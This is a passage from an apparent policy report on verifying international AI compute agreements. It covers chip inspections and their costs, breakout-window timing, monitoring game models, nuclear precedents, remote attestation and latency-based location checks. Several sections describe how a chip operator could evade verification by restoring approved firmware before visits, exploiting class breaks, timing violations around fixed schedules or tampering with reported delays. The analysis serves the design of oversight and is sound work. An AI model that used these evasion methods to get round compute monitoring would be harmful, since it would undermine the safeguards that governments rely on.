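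Removing the cold plate would let inspectors read the markings on the chip's package and look for drilling or cutting. It also breaks the layer that carries heat from the chip to the plate, so a technician has to clean both surfaces, apply new material, refit the plate and test for leaks. A mistake could ruin the chip or soak the tray. The maker might also void the warranty if its own technicians didn't do the work, so an agreement would have to settle in advance who pays for damage.

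A cheaper method would be to put a numbered seal across each cold plate at the factory. Inspectors would then remove only the plates with suspicious seals and a few others at random. The seals would have to survive years of heat and vibration, and legitimate repairs would break some of them. An external examination would not reveal an attack that leaves no physical mark.

### Reading the logs and firmware

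In Shavit's proposal, inspectors next copy the fingerprints of AI models from the chip's log. They can take the fingerprints away without learning the models' weights, and later check them against the operator's training records.

Inspectors can check the firmware with a method that *AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021) proposed for the software of military systems such as drones. They keep a hash of the approved code at the first inspection, then hash the code again at later visits and compare the two hashes, so they don't have to take a copy of the code away.

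The reliability of this method depends on what reads the firmware. If inspectors read it through the chip itself, altered firmware could return a clean copy. Using a separate instrument to read the memory component that stores the firmware avoids this, but requires opening the tray and connecting a foreign device to it. This reading would also miss altered firmware that the operator had replaced before the inspection.

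### Laboratory examination

A few chips could go to a laboratory, where X-rays can show parts added inside the package. To see the circuits, technicians have to strip and photograph the chip layer by layer, which destroys the chip. They can then look for edited connections or compare the chip with one of the same model that the verifier took from the factory.

Checking whether a scanned layout matches the code that describes the chip's intended design is still a research problem, which Baker and colleagues list among their open challenges. Until someone solves it, the laboratory can probably confirm suspected tampering in one area of a chip more easily than it can rule out tampering across the whole chip. The comparison would also miss sabotage that leaves the layout unchanged, such as the altered dopants that Cankaya describes.

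### What inspectors have tried on AI hardware

The physical inspections that Scher and Thiergart say could begin immediately are visits in which inspectors count chips and install cameras to show that none leave. There is much less experience with the later steps.

| Step | Experience with AI hardware |
|---|---|
| Checking documents, labels and serial numbers | In use for export controls; replicas allegedly deceived inspectors |
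| Attestation of a running chip | In use with cooperative owners; proposed as a check during inspections |
| Looking for tampering on trays and chips | Proposed; nuclear inspectors routinely check seals |
| Reading logs of AI training | Proposed; today's chips don't keep such logs |
| Sending chosen chips to the verifier | Proposed; data centers already replace failed chips |
| Comparing a chip's circuits with its design | Unsolved research problem |

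Avellar and Grunewald rate on-site inspection as "established" and highly effective for finding out whether chips are at a location. A visit for that purpose mostly involves the first two rows. The rating is little evidence of whether the same visit would detect altered firmware or a rewired circuit.

### The cost of inspecting 300 chips

The biggest cost may be idle hardware. MIRI's estimates for its sensors imply that a rack of AI servers costs roughly $4 million, or about $2,700 a day over four years. An operator that rents out its chips also loses the revenue that would have covered the building and staff and left a profit, so suppose an idle rack costs $5,000 a day.

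To roughly estimate downtime, Baker assumed that examining one chip would take 100 chips out of use for a day. Inspecting 300 chips would then take up 30,000 chip-days. At 72 chips to a rack, that is about 417 rack-days, which would cost $2.1 million. If the operator could shut down only the selected trays, and each tray held one selected chip, 300 trays of four chips would be idle for a day, at a cost of about $83,000.

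Labour adds less. Shavit guesses that an inspector could check 1,000 chips a year, or about four per working day, so 300 chips would take 75 inspector-days. At an assumed $2,000 a day, including travel and escorts, that is $150,000, which brings the whole inspection to between about $230,000 and $2.2 million. The racks for a site with 100,000 chips would cost about $5.6 billion, so even the higher figure is 0.04 percent of the price of the hardware.

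Laboratory work could add a lot to the cost. Each accelerator costs about $55,000, including its share of the rack, so destroying ten of the 300 would cost $550,000. If technicians couldn't separate an accelerator from its tray without ruining the other three, the loss would be $2.2 million.

These estimates assume that the rest of the data center keeps working. In a large training run, the chips exchange results constantly, and Shavit notes that when one chip freezes to save a fingerprint, the others may have to wait. Removing a chip can stop the run until the operator brings in a spare and restarts from a saved copy. If a run uses 16,000 chips and each restart takes an hour, one interruption costs about $46,000, and 300 separate interruptions cost almost $14 million. Pulling all the selected trays during a single pause would cost about $46,000 for each hour of the pause.

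The order of work could affect the cost of an inspection more than the number of chips inspected does. Inspectors could do the digital checks first, seal the selected trays, and open them at the next planned shutdown. The seals would have to reveal tampering reliably, because the operator would have unsupervised access to the trays until then.

Data centers already replace some accelerators, and Avellar and Grunewald argue that random requests for chips would add only a small fraction to this work. They cite a study of 1,056 NVIDIA A100s and H100s at an American supercomputing center, where staff physically replaced about 0.45 percent of the chips a year. Their argument holds if the requests are rare. At the same rate, a site with 100,000 chips would replace 450 a year, so one sample of 300 would add two-thirds to the year's work. Taking a sample of that size every month would make the year's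 work nine times as large.

### Sending servers to a neutral site

Shavit's alternative is to move the selected servers to a neutral site. Operators that care about secrecy may prefer this because no inspector enters the data center. The verifier can also use one well-equipped laboratory for chips from many owners. Shavit expects on-site visits to be cheaper when several of the selected chips are in the same building.

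Avellar and Grunewald propose something similar for export controls. An owner would have 24 to 48 hours to send a requested chip to a nearby American embassy, consulate or trade office, using an established courier. The short deadline is meant to show that the chip was already in the country. To limit disruption, the government could lend the owner a replacement from a reserve stock. The receiving offices would need secure storage and staff who can recognise replicas and swapped serial numbers. Avellar and Grunewald therefore suggest starting in a few places with a high risk of smuggling, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

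A two-day deadline is more useful against smuggling than against tampering, because it leaves little time to bring a chip back from another country but plenty of time to restore its firmware. Physical damage would still be present when the chip arrived, but inspectors would not learn what had surrounded it, such as unregistered chips in the same rack or a device attached to its cables.

Transport also keeps hardware idle for longer. If the operator sent 300 trays of four accelerators and had no replacements for five days, the lost time would cost about $417,000, five times as much as in the cheapest on-site case. It would probably be better to inspect a large sample from one building on site and send away only suspicious chips. Shipping makes more sense when inspectors need a few chips from each of many small owners.

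### Protecting the operator's secrets

An operator's main fears are that inspectors might copy the weights of a valuable AI model or leave behind a device that steals the weights later.

Shavit proposes removing the storage drives before servers are transported. This works well with the logging system, which keeps the full copy of the weights in the operator's own storage and can keep the fingerprint in a small permanent memory on the chip. Inspectors therefore receive the fingerprint without the weights. The accelerator's main memory also loses its contents without power, although the operator might want to confirm that it is empty before the server leaves.

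Inside the building, the two sides can agree on *managed access*, which lets inspectors see enough to check the rule while the operator hides what is irrelevant to it. The operator might turn off screens, escort the inspectors along a fixed route, and cover equipment, a practice arms-control specialists call *shrouding*. Wasil and colleagues suggest that inspectors could confirm, without learning exactly what the chips are doing, that nobody is carrying out a forbidden training run.

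In *AI Verification*, Mittelsteadt divided a military system into "verification zones", which are open to inspectors, and "quarantine zones", which are closed to them. Inspectors must assume that the closed zones may contain AI. In a data center, the accelerator trays could be open and the storage servers closed. But a closed rack could hold unregistered accelerators, so the verifier would need another way to check it, such as measuring its power use.

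A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would vary inspectors' access by site. Foreign inspectors could have less physical access to more sensitive facilities, with more automated monitoring and stricter security during visits. But violations may matter most at the most sensitive sites, where automated monitoring would have to cover whatever inspectors couldn't see.

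To prevent inspectors from planting devices, the operator's technicians could do all the handling while the inspectors watch and give instructions. But a technician who handles the evidence can damage it, so each side needs to see clearly what the other is doing. Drawing the inspection team from several countries would also make it harder for one government to use the visit for spying, since its inspector would have to deceive colleagues as well as the operator.

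The inspectors' instruments are harder to agree on. The inspectors could bring several identical readers and let the operator choose one to take apart and another for the inspection. Aumann and Lindell's protocol similarly opens all but one copy of a computation and uses the one that remains. Taking a reader apart might reveal a crude listening device but miss a hidden flaw in the processor. The operator could reduce the remaining risk by destroying the reader used in the inspection after the inspectors have copied down its results.

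Avellar and Grunewald propose that inspectors take photographs stamped with the time and location and upload them to a government database. A company that needs an export licence might accept this, but a rival state probably wouldn't want pictures of its most advanced data center in a foreign database. It might insist that both sides review each image before it leaves the site.

Video can replace some visits. In Avellar and Grunewald's version, an employee carries a camera through the building while a remote auditor chooses where to go, which racks to open and which serial numbers to show. The auditor might ask the employee to hold up a code to prove that the video is live. Avellar and Grunewald rate this as less effective than a visit because the company could stage the scene or generate false video with AI. The auditor also cannot touch anything, which rules out most tests for tampering.

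### What arms-control inspections show

States have accepted intrusive visits before. Baker notes that nearly all states disclose the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where they based nuclear weapons. Baker thinks governments could also come to accept inspectors near AI chips, provided that researchers develop ways to inspect the chips without exposing secrets. The comparison is encouraging but incomplete, because someone who copies a model's weights has taken the whole product, and counting missiles carries no similar risk of theft.

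Nuclear inspections also show that operators can tolerate some downtime. A full inventory at a large facility can occupy up to ten inspectors for 7 to 14 days, and inventories tend to involve a shutdown. The 300-chip inspection would take ten inspectors about seven and a half working days. Around 2019 and 2020, the IAEA carried out about 2,900 field inspections a year and checked about 25,000 seals.

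New START is a closer precedent for inspections between rival states but a weaker one for detecting tampering. According to Wasil and colleagues, the treaty's inspectors confirmed the number of warheads on missiles, counted nuclear weapons on bombers, and checked that each side had converted or eliminated weapons as declared. These tasks resemble counting accelerators and reading serial numbers. Inspectors didn't have to determine whether a complicated electronic device's reports were accurate.

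A quota like the treaty's 18 inspections a year would limit the chance of finding altered AI chips, however many chips inspectors examined on each visit. If only one of a country's 100 declared data centers had altered chips, inspectors who visited 18 different sites at random in a year would have an 18 percent chance of reaching it. Inspectors could avoid this limit by asking sites to send in chips, since they could ask every site without using up a visit.

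States might prefer to station inspectors permanently at a few critical sites. The earlier START I treaty provided for continuous monitoring of specific facilities. The 2025 draft treaty cites a civilian example, American slaughterhouses, which can't operate unless federal inspectors are present. Permanent inspectors would travel less and wouldn't need to give notice, but the operator would have to accept foreign inspectors in the building all year.

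Any of these rights can lapse. The United States and Russia suspended New START inspections during the COVID-19 pandemic, while the IAEA continued its own inspections. Russia later suspended its participation in New START during its invasion of Ukraine.

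## How often to inspect: attack time and the breakout window

Finding an altered chip is of little use if it is too late to act. Baker writes that states must be able to catch violators quickly as well as reliably, or harmful violations would become much more likely. How often inspectors must visit therefore depends on how long a violation takes, from the first altered chip to the operator getting what it wanted.

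### The timing condition

An operator that wants to cheat has to develop a method of tampering, apply it to enough chips to matter, and use those chips for the forbidden work. The attack time is how long the second stage takes. Meanwhile, the verifier has to wait for the next inspection, analyse what the inspectors bring back, and get governments to respond.

Suppose inspectors come on fixed dates that the operator knows. The operator does best to start altering chips as soon as they leave, because it then has a full inspection interval before anyone looks again. A response comes in time only if

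inspection interval + analysis time + response time < attack time + time for the violation to pay off.

The breakout window is the time a violation takes to benefit the violator, and it depends on the rule. Under a cap on training, the violator benefits once the forbidden model is finished, because they can then copy it. Under an export control, the violator starts to benefit on the day someone switches on a smuggled chip, so inspections can limit the benefit but can't prevent it.

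Shavit allows 30 days for detection after a training run ends. That is too long if the finished model is itself the danger, but it may be short enough if the operator still needs months to test and deploy the model. To catch a run before it finishes, Shavit suggests setting the threshold at a fraction of the forbidden size and sampling chips on a rolling basis. A threshold at a quarter of the forbidden size would require about four times as many samples.

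The condition also assumes that the next inspection exposes the tampering. If each inspection has only a 50 percent chance of doing so, the verifier needs four inspections for a 94 percent chance of detection, so the left-hand side of the condition must include four inspection intervals instead of one.

### Why preparation does not count

When deciding how often to inspect, a verifier can't count the time an operator spends developing an attack method, because the operator can do this work in secret on spare chips. Development might take years, far longer than any other stage, but the verifier can count only the time after the operator alters a chip that inspectors might examine.

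Nuclear inspectors make the same assumption. The IAEA's safeguards glossary defines *conversion time* as the time a state would need to turn nuclear material into the metal components of a bomb. The IAEA assumes that the state has already built the facilities, tested the processes on dummy components, and made and tested the non-nuclear parts.

The time needed to develop an attack would matter again if the verifier could keep making old attacks useless. If the chipmaker updated the firmware every three months, and each update happened to close the flaw the operator was using, the operator would have to find a new one each time. But the verifier can't count on an update to close a flaw that only the operator knows about, and updates would do little against attacks on the circuits themselves.

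### Two worked examples

Suppose an operator has 50 laboratory benches working day and night, and altering a chip takes two hours. Altering 10,000 chips takes

10,000 × 2 / 50 = 400 hours,

or about 17 days. The two hours are an assumption. At the earlier rate of one chip per bench per day, it would take 200 days. The operator can also shorten the attack by adding benches, so attack time depends on the operator's budget as much as on the chip's design. With a class break, it might take only hours to send altered firmware to a whole data center.

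For the second example, which concerns the use of the chips, suppose 100,000 chips each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, which is 40 percent of the peak speed that Shavit gives for the H100. Together they perform 4 × 10^19 operations a second and reach 10^26 operations in about 29 days. A run of 10^25 operations would take less than three days. According to Ansari, the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model above that level has "high impact capabilities".

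An operator with only 50 benches can't have both a short attack and a short training run. If it alters only 10,000 chips, the attack takes 17 days and the training run of 10^26 operations takes 289, for a total of 306. If it alters all 100,000 chips before starting the run, the attack takes 167 days and the run takes 29, for a total of 196.

The operator could do better by putting each chip to work as soon as it leaves the bench. Fifty benches produce 600 altered chips a day, and each chip performs about 3.46 × 10^19 operations a day. After *t* days the chips have completed

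600 × 3.46 × 10^19 × *t*²/2

operations, which reaches 10^26 after about 98 days, when the operator has altered some 59,000 chips. Training on a cluster that grows every day would be awkward, so the real figure would probably be higher.

### Weekly, monthly and yearly inspections

Suppose the next inspection always exposes the tampering, analysis takes 7 days and the response takes 14. In the worst case, the response comes 28 days after the start of the violation with weekly inspections, 51 days with monthly ones and 386 days with yearly ones. The table compares these delays with the breakout windows of five violations.

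| Violation | Breakout window | Weekly inspections | Monthly inspections | Yearly inspections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alter 10,000 chips on 50 benches, then train to 10^26 operations | 306 days | In time | In time | 80 days late |
| Alter chips on 50 benches and use each at once, to 10^26 | 98 days | In time | In time | 288 days late |
| Alter 100,000 chips on 500 benches, then train to 10^26 | 46 days | In time | 5 days late | 340 days late |
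| Alter the firmware of 100,000 chips in a day, then train to 10^26 | 30 days | In time | 21 days late | 356 days late |
| Alter the firmware of 100,000 chips in a day, then train to 10^25 | 4 days | 24 days late | 47 days late | 382 days late |

Monthly inspections are enough if the operator has to alter chips by hand and has few benches. Yearly inspections are too infrequent for every violation in the table, although they could still expose a violation afterwards. The figures in the two firmware rows are optimistic because inspectors may not recognise altered firmware.

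More frequent visits can't prevent the last violation. Even if inspectors lived in the data center, the response would be 17 days late, because analysis and response alone take 21 days. The verifier would have to shorten those stages, for instance by agreeing in advance that the operator will switch off suspect racks while a laboratory examines the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten note that an operator can cut the power to every chip in a facility from a single point, so the physical part of a response could be quick.

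Koopmanschap and Barten also argue that a falling compute threshold does not by itself weaken the monitoring of known sites, because the verifier monitors each chip individually. They have in mind regimes where inspectors would at first have ongoing physical access to the chips. Their argument is weaker for periodic inspections, because a lower threshold shortens the forbidden training run, which may then fit between two visits.

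Inspecting a site with 100,000 chips every week would add about 1 to 8 percent to the cost of its racks. The earlier estimate was $230,000 to $2.2 million for an inspection of 300 chips, so weekly visits would cost about $12 million to $114 million a year. The cost of the racks, spread over four years, is about $1.4 billion a year.

But weekly samples could be much smaller, because an operator in a hurry has to alter many chips. If the operator with 50 benches has a stock of 100,000 chips, 4.2 percent of them are altered after a week, and a reliable inspector who checks 30 chips has a 72 percent chance of finding an altered one. A second visit a week later raises the combined chance to 98 percent. Each visit would cost roughly a tenth as much as the 300-chip inspection. The verifier could add a large sample once or twice a year to look for smaller, slower violations.

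### Fixed, random and unannounced visits

Under a fixed schedule, a reliable inspector always catches the violation in time if the interval between inspections is short enough to meet the timing condition. If the interval is too long, an operator that starts just after a visit will finish before anyone can stop it.

With random visits, the operator never knows when it is safe to start. Suppose a continuing violation would come to light at an average rate of *m* findings a month, at random moments. The chance of no finding in a very short time *t* is about 1 − *mt*. Multiplying these chances across a window of *w* months gives *e*^(−*mw*), so the chance of at least one finding is

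1 − *e*^(−*mw*).

The rate *m* is the number of visits a month multiplied by the chance that a visit exposes the violation. The window *w* is the breakout window minus the time for analysis and response.

In the example with 500 benches, 25 of the 46 days remain. Fixed visits every 25 days would be just enough to catch the operator every time. Random visits at the same average rate would catch it in time only 63 percent of the time. To raise this to 95 percent, the verifier would need about three times as many visits, or one every 8.3 days on average. But random visits depend less on correct assumptions about the operator. If secret extra benches cut the remaining time to 12 days, an operator that timed its start well would always evade the 25-day schedule. Random visits every 8.3 days on average would still catch it in time 76 percent of the time.

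Avenhaus and Krieger (2010), in *Unannounced Interim Inspections*, studied this choice for nuclear facilities. In one of their models, an inspector can visit once during the year, at the end of the first, second or third quarter, and a full inventory at the end of the year exposes any undetected violation. If the visit always comes at mid-year, an operator who starts a violation at New Year or just after the visit has six months before detection.

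The inspector can lower this average by choosing the date at random. When inspectors never miss a violation, the best plan is to visit at the end of the first quarter with probability 1/3, at mid-year with probability 1/2, and at the end of the third quarter with probability 1/6. The expected time to detection is then 11/6 quarters, or five and a half months. The gain is small, and the worst case is longer, since an operator that starts at New Year goes undetected for nine months if the visit comes at the end of the third quarter.

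The better plan depends on whether the inspector wants to detect a violation as early as possible or must detect it within a critical time, a distinction Avenhaus and Krieger make. If the critical time is six months, the fixed mid-year visit always meets it and the random plan sometimes doesn't. If it is three months, the operator can always avoid timely detection under the fixed plan, while an inspector who picks one of the three dates with equal probability has at least a one-in-three chance of catching the violation in time. A cap on AI training is closer to the critical-time case, because a finding loses much of its value once the operator can copy the model. *A sequential attribute sampling inspection game for item facilities* (2001) also uses a critical time, for sites that store large numbers of identical items.

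More thorough visits can only partly substitute for more frequent ones. Avenhaus and Krieger calculate that, at a storage site with 100 seals, an inspector could keep the expected detection time to six months by checking 84 seals in one visit, 50 in each of two visits, or 46 in each of three. The single visit requires the fewest checks in total. But with one visit a year, even checking all 100 seals could not bring the expected detection time below five and a half months.

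A quota can undo some of the benefit of random timing. If an agreement allows one surprise visit a month and the inspectors come on the 2nd, the operator knows they won't return until the next month. The verifier can avoid this by drawing each date without regard to earlier visits, so that the number of visits varies from year to year. Treaties with a fixed quota, such as New START's 18 inspections a year, don't allow this, and after the last inspection the other side knows there will be no more until the new year.

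Random visits also need to be unannounced, or the operator will have time to restore approved firmware. Avenhaus and Krieger report that in the European Union, the regional nuclear inspectorate EURATOM keeps its regular inspections, while the IAEA replaces some of its scheduled visits with unannounced ones. A similar mix would probably suit AI chips. Fixed visits could be frequent enough to guarantee a timely response to slow, manual attacks, and surprise visits would give some chance of catching faster ones.

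### A window that shrinks as computing power grows

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) applies the formula for random findings to an agreement between two countries. Both pause the development of more capable AI but continue their safety research. One country leads by six months. If the follower secretly resumed development, it would need 12 months to reach the paused leader, rather than six, because 81 percent of its initial progress comes from knowledge that spreads from the leader, and this source shrinks as the gap closes. The leader has to detect the breakout and restart its own programme within those 12 months.

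Gan then sets the value of mutual restraint at 2.5 for each country, an open race at 1.0, and a secret breakout that the rival doesn't answer at 3.2. With these values, a 32 percent chance of being caught is just enough to make cheating no better than complying. If the leader can restart at once, reaching that chance takes 0.0319 findings a month, or one every 31 months on average.

At that rate, 68 percent of breakouts would still succeed. The monitoring protects the leader only if the follower weighs the outcomes as Gan assumes and therefore never tries. A government that doubted this might want most attempts to fail. To hold the success rate to *β*, it would need at least

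*m* = ln(1/*β*)/*w*

findings a month. With *β* at 5 percent and *w* at 12 months, *m* is about 0.25, or one finding every four months on average. That is almost eight times the rate needed for deterrence.

Neither country in Gan's model would pay for enough monitoring to produce 0.25 findings a month. The countries pay for monitoring out of what they gain by cooperating, and at Gan's baseline cost that gain covers at most 0.056 findings a month. The cost would have to fall by almost 80 percent before both would accept the higher rate.

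Detecting a violation could also take many visits. Suppose the violation is at one of 100 declared data centers, and any visit to that site exposes it. Inspectors who choose sites at random would need 25 visits a month, or 300 a year, to average 0.25 findings a month.

The model's main result is that the longer the pause lasts, the faster the follower could catch up if it broke out. Gan assumes that both countries keep adding computing power, which doubles every six months, while the follower's capability stays frozen. The table shows how the follower's catch-up time falls. The last column applies the formula for *β* to Gan's figures.

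| Month of the pause | Catch-up time | Findings a month needed for deterrence | Findings a month needed to hold success to 5 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.032 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 0.037 | 0.29 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 0.045 | 0.35 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 0.054 | 0.42 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.067 | 0.52 |

An inspection standard that works at the start can therefore become too slow later. If the follower broke out in month 12 and the leader found out ten months later, the leader would have met the original 12-month deadline for detecting a breakout, but the follower would already be ahead.

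In the baseline case, both countries are willing to pay for enough monitoring to deter a breakout until month 18.9. After that, deterrence costs more than they gain from cooperating. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation lasts until month 31.8, by which time a breakout could not succeed before the planned 36-month pause ends. If monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement can't start.

Delays in responding also make cooperation end sooner. It ends in month 14.8 if the leader needs one month to restart, and in month 10.9 if it needs two. The countries' similarity matters even more. A follower that was still six months behind but had as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, and at the baseline cost the two could not sustain an agreement even at the start.

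The model is illustrative, and its dates are not forecasts. Gan says no evidence guides some of the national values, and the cost of monitoring is also a chosen number. The model assumes that findings are always true and public. It also treats being overtaken during the pause as a strategic defeat, although the leader in that scenario still reaches the most advanced level of AI first after its scheduled restart.

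Computing power may also grow more slowly than assumed. Epoch AI's figure of 2.5-fold annual growth in sales would mean a doubling about every nine months. A pause might also lead companies to buy fewer chips. Slower growth would move all the dates later, but the verifier will still have less time each year as long as computing power keeps growing and the agreement doesn't limit it. Growth at a single site also shortens the time available. If the data center in the earlier example doubled its chips, the 29-day training run would take about two weeks.

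### Nuclear timeliness goals

The IAEA has long planned its inspections around a similar deadline. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes the agency's rule that detection time should roughly match conversion time. The table compares the conversion times in the IAEA's glossary with the agency's traditional goals for detecting a diversion.

| Material | Conversion time | Detection goal |
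|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Unirradiated compounds of these materials | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20 percent, and thorium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

For the first two materials, the detection goal is longer than the conversion time. A state that had prepared everything in advance could have finished bomb components before the agency noticed the material was gone.

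The agency also distinguishes *abrupt diversion*, in which a state takes enough material for a bomb at once, from *protracted diversion*, in which it takes small amounts over a longer period. Interim inspections can reveal abrupt diversion, and accounts covering the whole period can reveal protracted diversion. Similarly, inspectors of AI chips could check small samples often to detect tampering with many chips at once, and large samples occasionally to detect tampering with a few chips at a time.

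Nuclear conversion times are a better basis for an inspection schedule than chip attack times would be. Chemistry and metalworking limit how fast a state can turn spent fuel into metal, and outsiders can estimate those limits. But a chip operator can cut its attack time by buying more benches or finding a firmware flaw, and the verifier may not learn of either. The amount that matters is also more stable for nuclear material. The IAEA uses 8 kilograms as the significant quantity of plutonium, whereas the computation needed for a dangerous AI model falls as training methods improve. Diverted plutonium is also missing from its container when inspectors arrive, while an altered chip is still in its rack and may be running approved firmware again.

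The timing condition for chips is also easier for the verifier to meet than the IAEA's rule. The IAEA's conversion time excludes the time needed to transport the material and assemble the bomb. An equally cautious chip verifier would count only the attack time, not the training that follows. It could not meet that stricter condition against the 17-day attack however often it inspected, because analysis and response alone take 21 days in the example.

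Nuclear inspectors have also had more time to recover from their mistakes. According to Baker, every secret programme that the IAEA's older system missed was discovered or abandoned before it produced a bomb, though Iraq came close. A secret bomb programme usually takes years, but 100,000 altered chips could finish a forbidden training run in a month.

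## Attestation failures and missed check-ins as signs of tampering

Even weekly inspections leave a data center unobserved for days at a time, which may be long enough for an operator to alter the firmware on every chip. Between inspections, the chips can report to the verifier daily or hourly. The verifier can challenge a chip to prove which firmware it is running, and can treat a missing report as a possible sign of tampering.

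### Remote attestation step by step

Remote attestation starts when the verifier sends a *challenge*, a long random number it has never used before. The chip's reply must include that number. Otherwise, the operator could record a good reply, alter the firmware, and play the recording back later.

The chip then measures its firmware, which means computing a hash of it. In a common arrangement this happens as the chip powers on. The root of trust hashes the first piece of firmware before running it, that piece hashes the next, and so on. The chip adds each hash to a running record. If *R*ₙ₋₁ is the record so far and *F*ₙ is the next piece of firmware, the new record is

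*R*ₙ = hash(*R*ₙ₋₁, hash(*F*ₙ)).

Altered firmware can add to this record but can't remove its own entry, because the previous piece of code made that entry before the firmware ran.

Next, the chip signs the challenge and the measurements with its private key. A certificate from the manufacturer links that key to one particular chip.

Finally, the verifier checks the certificate, the signature and the challenge, and compares the measurements with a list of approved values. NVIDIA produces its approved values for each new version of the firmware. Software on the customer's server collects the signed measurements and sends them to an NVIDIA service, which returns a pass or a fail. A regulator that used this service would be trusting NVIDIA to write the firmware, define what counts as approved and judge the result. The American government might accept that, but a rival state would probably want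 to make the comparison itself.

Attestation checks a chip's firmware but not its AI workload, so a chip that passes could still be training a forbidden model. A chip may also pass after an attacker exploits a flaw in approved firmware while it is running, because the stored code may still produce the right hash. If the same exploit works on every chip in the building (a "class break"), they could all be compromised and still pass.

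### Check-ins

Attestation reveals nothing about a chip that doesn't reply, and a smuggler can prevent a reply by unplugging the network cable. A check-in is a scheduled message, so its absence is a signal. When one is missed, the verifier knows which chip has stopped reporting, roughly when it stopped, and its last known location. A missed check-in only gives the verifier a reason to ask questions and doesn't stop the chip, as an expired licence would.

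A useful check-in would contain a fresh attestation and a reply to a location check. The verifier should send the challenge at an unpredictable time within the scheduled day. If the challenge always came at noon, the operator could reload the approved firmware shortly before.

### Timing a chip's replies

In the location checks described in the first section, the operator can delay a reply to make a chip seem farther from the trusted server, but can't make it seem closer. A quick reply therefore proves that whatever signed it is nearby, while a slow reply proves very little about the signer's location.

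Suppose an operator reports that a chip is in Singapore, nearly 2,000 kilometres from Hainan, China's southernmost province. A signal would need at least 13 milliseconds to travel from Singapore to Hainan and back, so a chip that replies to a Singapore server within 10 milliseconds can't be in China. In practice the round trip would take even longer, because light in optical fibre travels at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum and cables don't run straight. The verifier should still use the vacuum speed in its calculation, since an operator might use a radio link for part of the route.

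Ruling out China is much harder for a chip in Hanoi, because the city is less than 150 kilometres from the Chinese border. The chip would have to reply to a local server in under a millisecond.

Every extra millisecond in the reply time adds 150 kilometres to the limit on the chip's distance from the server. If signing takes the chip 5 milliseconds and the verifier subtracts that time, an operator who can sign instantly could be 750 kilometres farther away than the result suggests. It is safer to subtract nothing and place the servers closer, or to have the chip send a very simple reply first and sign it afterwards. Network congestion is less of a problem because the verifier can repeat the test and keep the fastest reply, which is valid evidence however slow the others are.

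Satellite positioning would be more precise, but IAPS prefers measuring delay because delay is harder to fake. IAPS estimated that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. That is within the range estimated earlier for inspecting 300 chips once.

### CSET's assessment of location checks

*Tracking AI Chips*, a 2026 report by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), is the most thorough comparison of ways to locate chips. They judged each method on whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. According to Feldgoise's interview with Tavenner, only physical inspections and timed location checks met all four criteria. Inspections by mail or video, inventory software, satellite positioning, and estimates based on the networks a chip connects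 to all fell short on security, and some also on accuracy or verifiability. This weakens the case for having owners send chips to a nearby embassy, although CSET was judging methods for routine use and an embassy might still be useful for examining a suspicious chip.

Timed checks did at least as well as inspections on cost in all of CSET's simulations, as the first section described, but their reliability is more limited. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), relaying an account in Tech Times, reports CSET's figure that the checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. Light covers that distance and back in about a fifth of a millisecond, so even small network delays can cause large errors in the location estimate. At that accuracy, a regulator can't reliably tell neighbouring data centers apart. The checks also can't show who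 is using a chip, so they wouldn't detect a Chinese company renting one in Malaysia.

CSET expects location checks to give investigators leads and force smugglers to spend money evading them. Feldgoise thinks the added cost could deter some smuggling but calls the amount unknowable. The verifier still needs attestation and inspections to detect when an operator alters chips without moving them.

### NVIDIA's fleet software

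In December 2025 NVIDIA announced optional software for monitoring the temperature, power use and performance of a customer's GPUs. The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* reported that the software would also estimate a chip's location from the delay in communicating with NVIDIA's servers. An NVIDIA official expected the estimate to be about as precise as those of other internet-based location services. According to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*, NVIDIA planned to start with its Blackwell chips and was looking at ways to support two older generations.

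NVIDIA's monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, became generally available in 2026. On 30 November NVIDIA said it would require the service for neoclouds (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States. It described Fleet Intelligence as a way for customers to verify the identity and location of their products for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security. It also promised to keep visiting customers' sites after delivery.

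NVIDIA says the service covers more than 100,000 GPUs, which would be half a percent of the roughly 20 million AI chips in Epoch AI's estimate for late 2025. Some of those GPUs may be from the Hopper generation, which the service monitors without attestation. No outside party has checked NVIDIA's figure, according to Voltgrid News, and the company gave no start date or list of affected chips. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that NVIDIA has not disclosed any penalty for noncompliance.

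Some customers may adopt the software anyway if it helps them buy chips. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that a vice president of International Computer Concepts, a reseller with a hub in Malaysia, said his company would install it if doing so helped get its customers approved.

CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag*, citing The Register, describes software that collects a chip's power use, temperature and network delay, has the data signed with the chip's built-in certificate, and sends it to NVIDIA. It is unclear which computer measures the delay. If software on the owner's server does, the owner might be able to change the number before the chip signs it. The signature would then prove which chip signed the number, but not that the number was true. Timing the reply at the trusted server avoids this problem.

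### Anomalies and what they suggest

Each anomaly in the table could be a sign of tampering, but each also has an innocent explanation.

| Anomaly | What it may mean | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware value missing from the approved list | Altered firmware, or an old version without the safeguard | An unfinished update |
| No valid signature | A replica, or a chip that erased its key when someone opened it | A fault in the chip or its software |
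| One identity seen in two places | Someone has copied the chip's key | An error in the register |
| Silence | The operator has moved, disconnected or opened the chip | Repair, power cut or network failure |
| Reply too slow for the declared site | The chip is farther away than declared | A congested or rerouted network |
| Reply too fast for the declared site | Whatever replied is somewhere else | A wrong address in the register |
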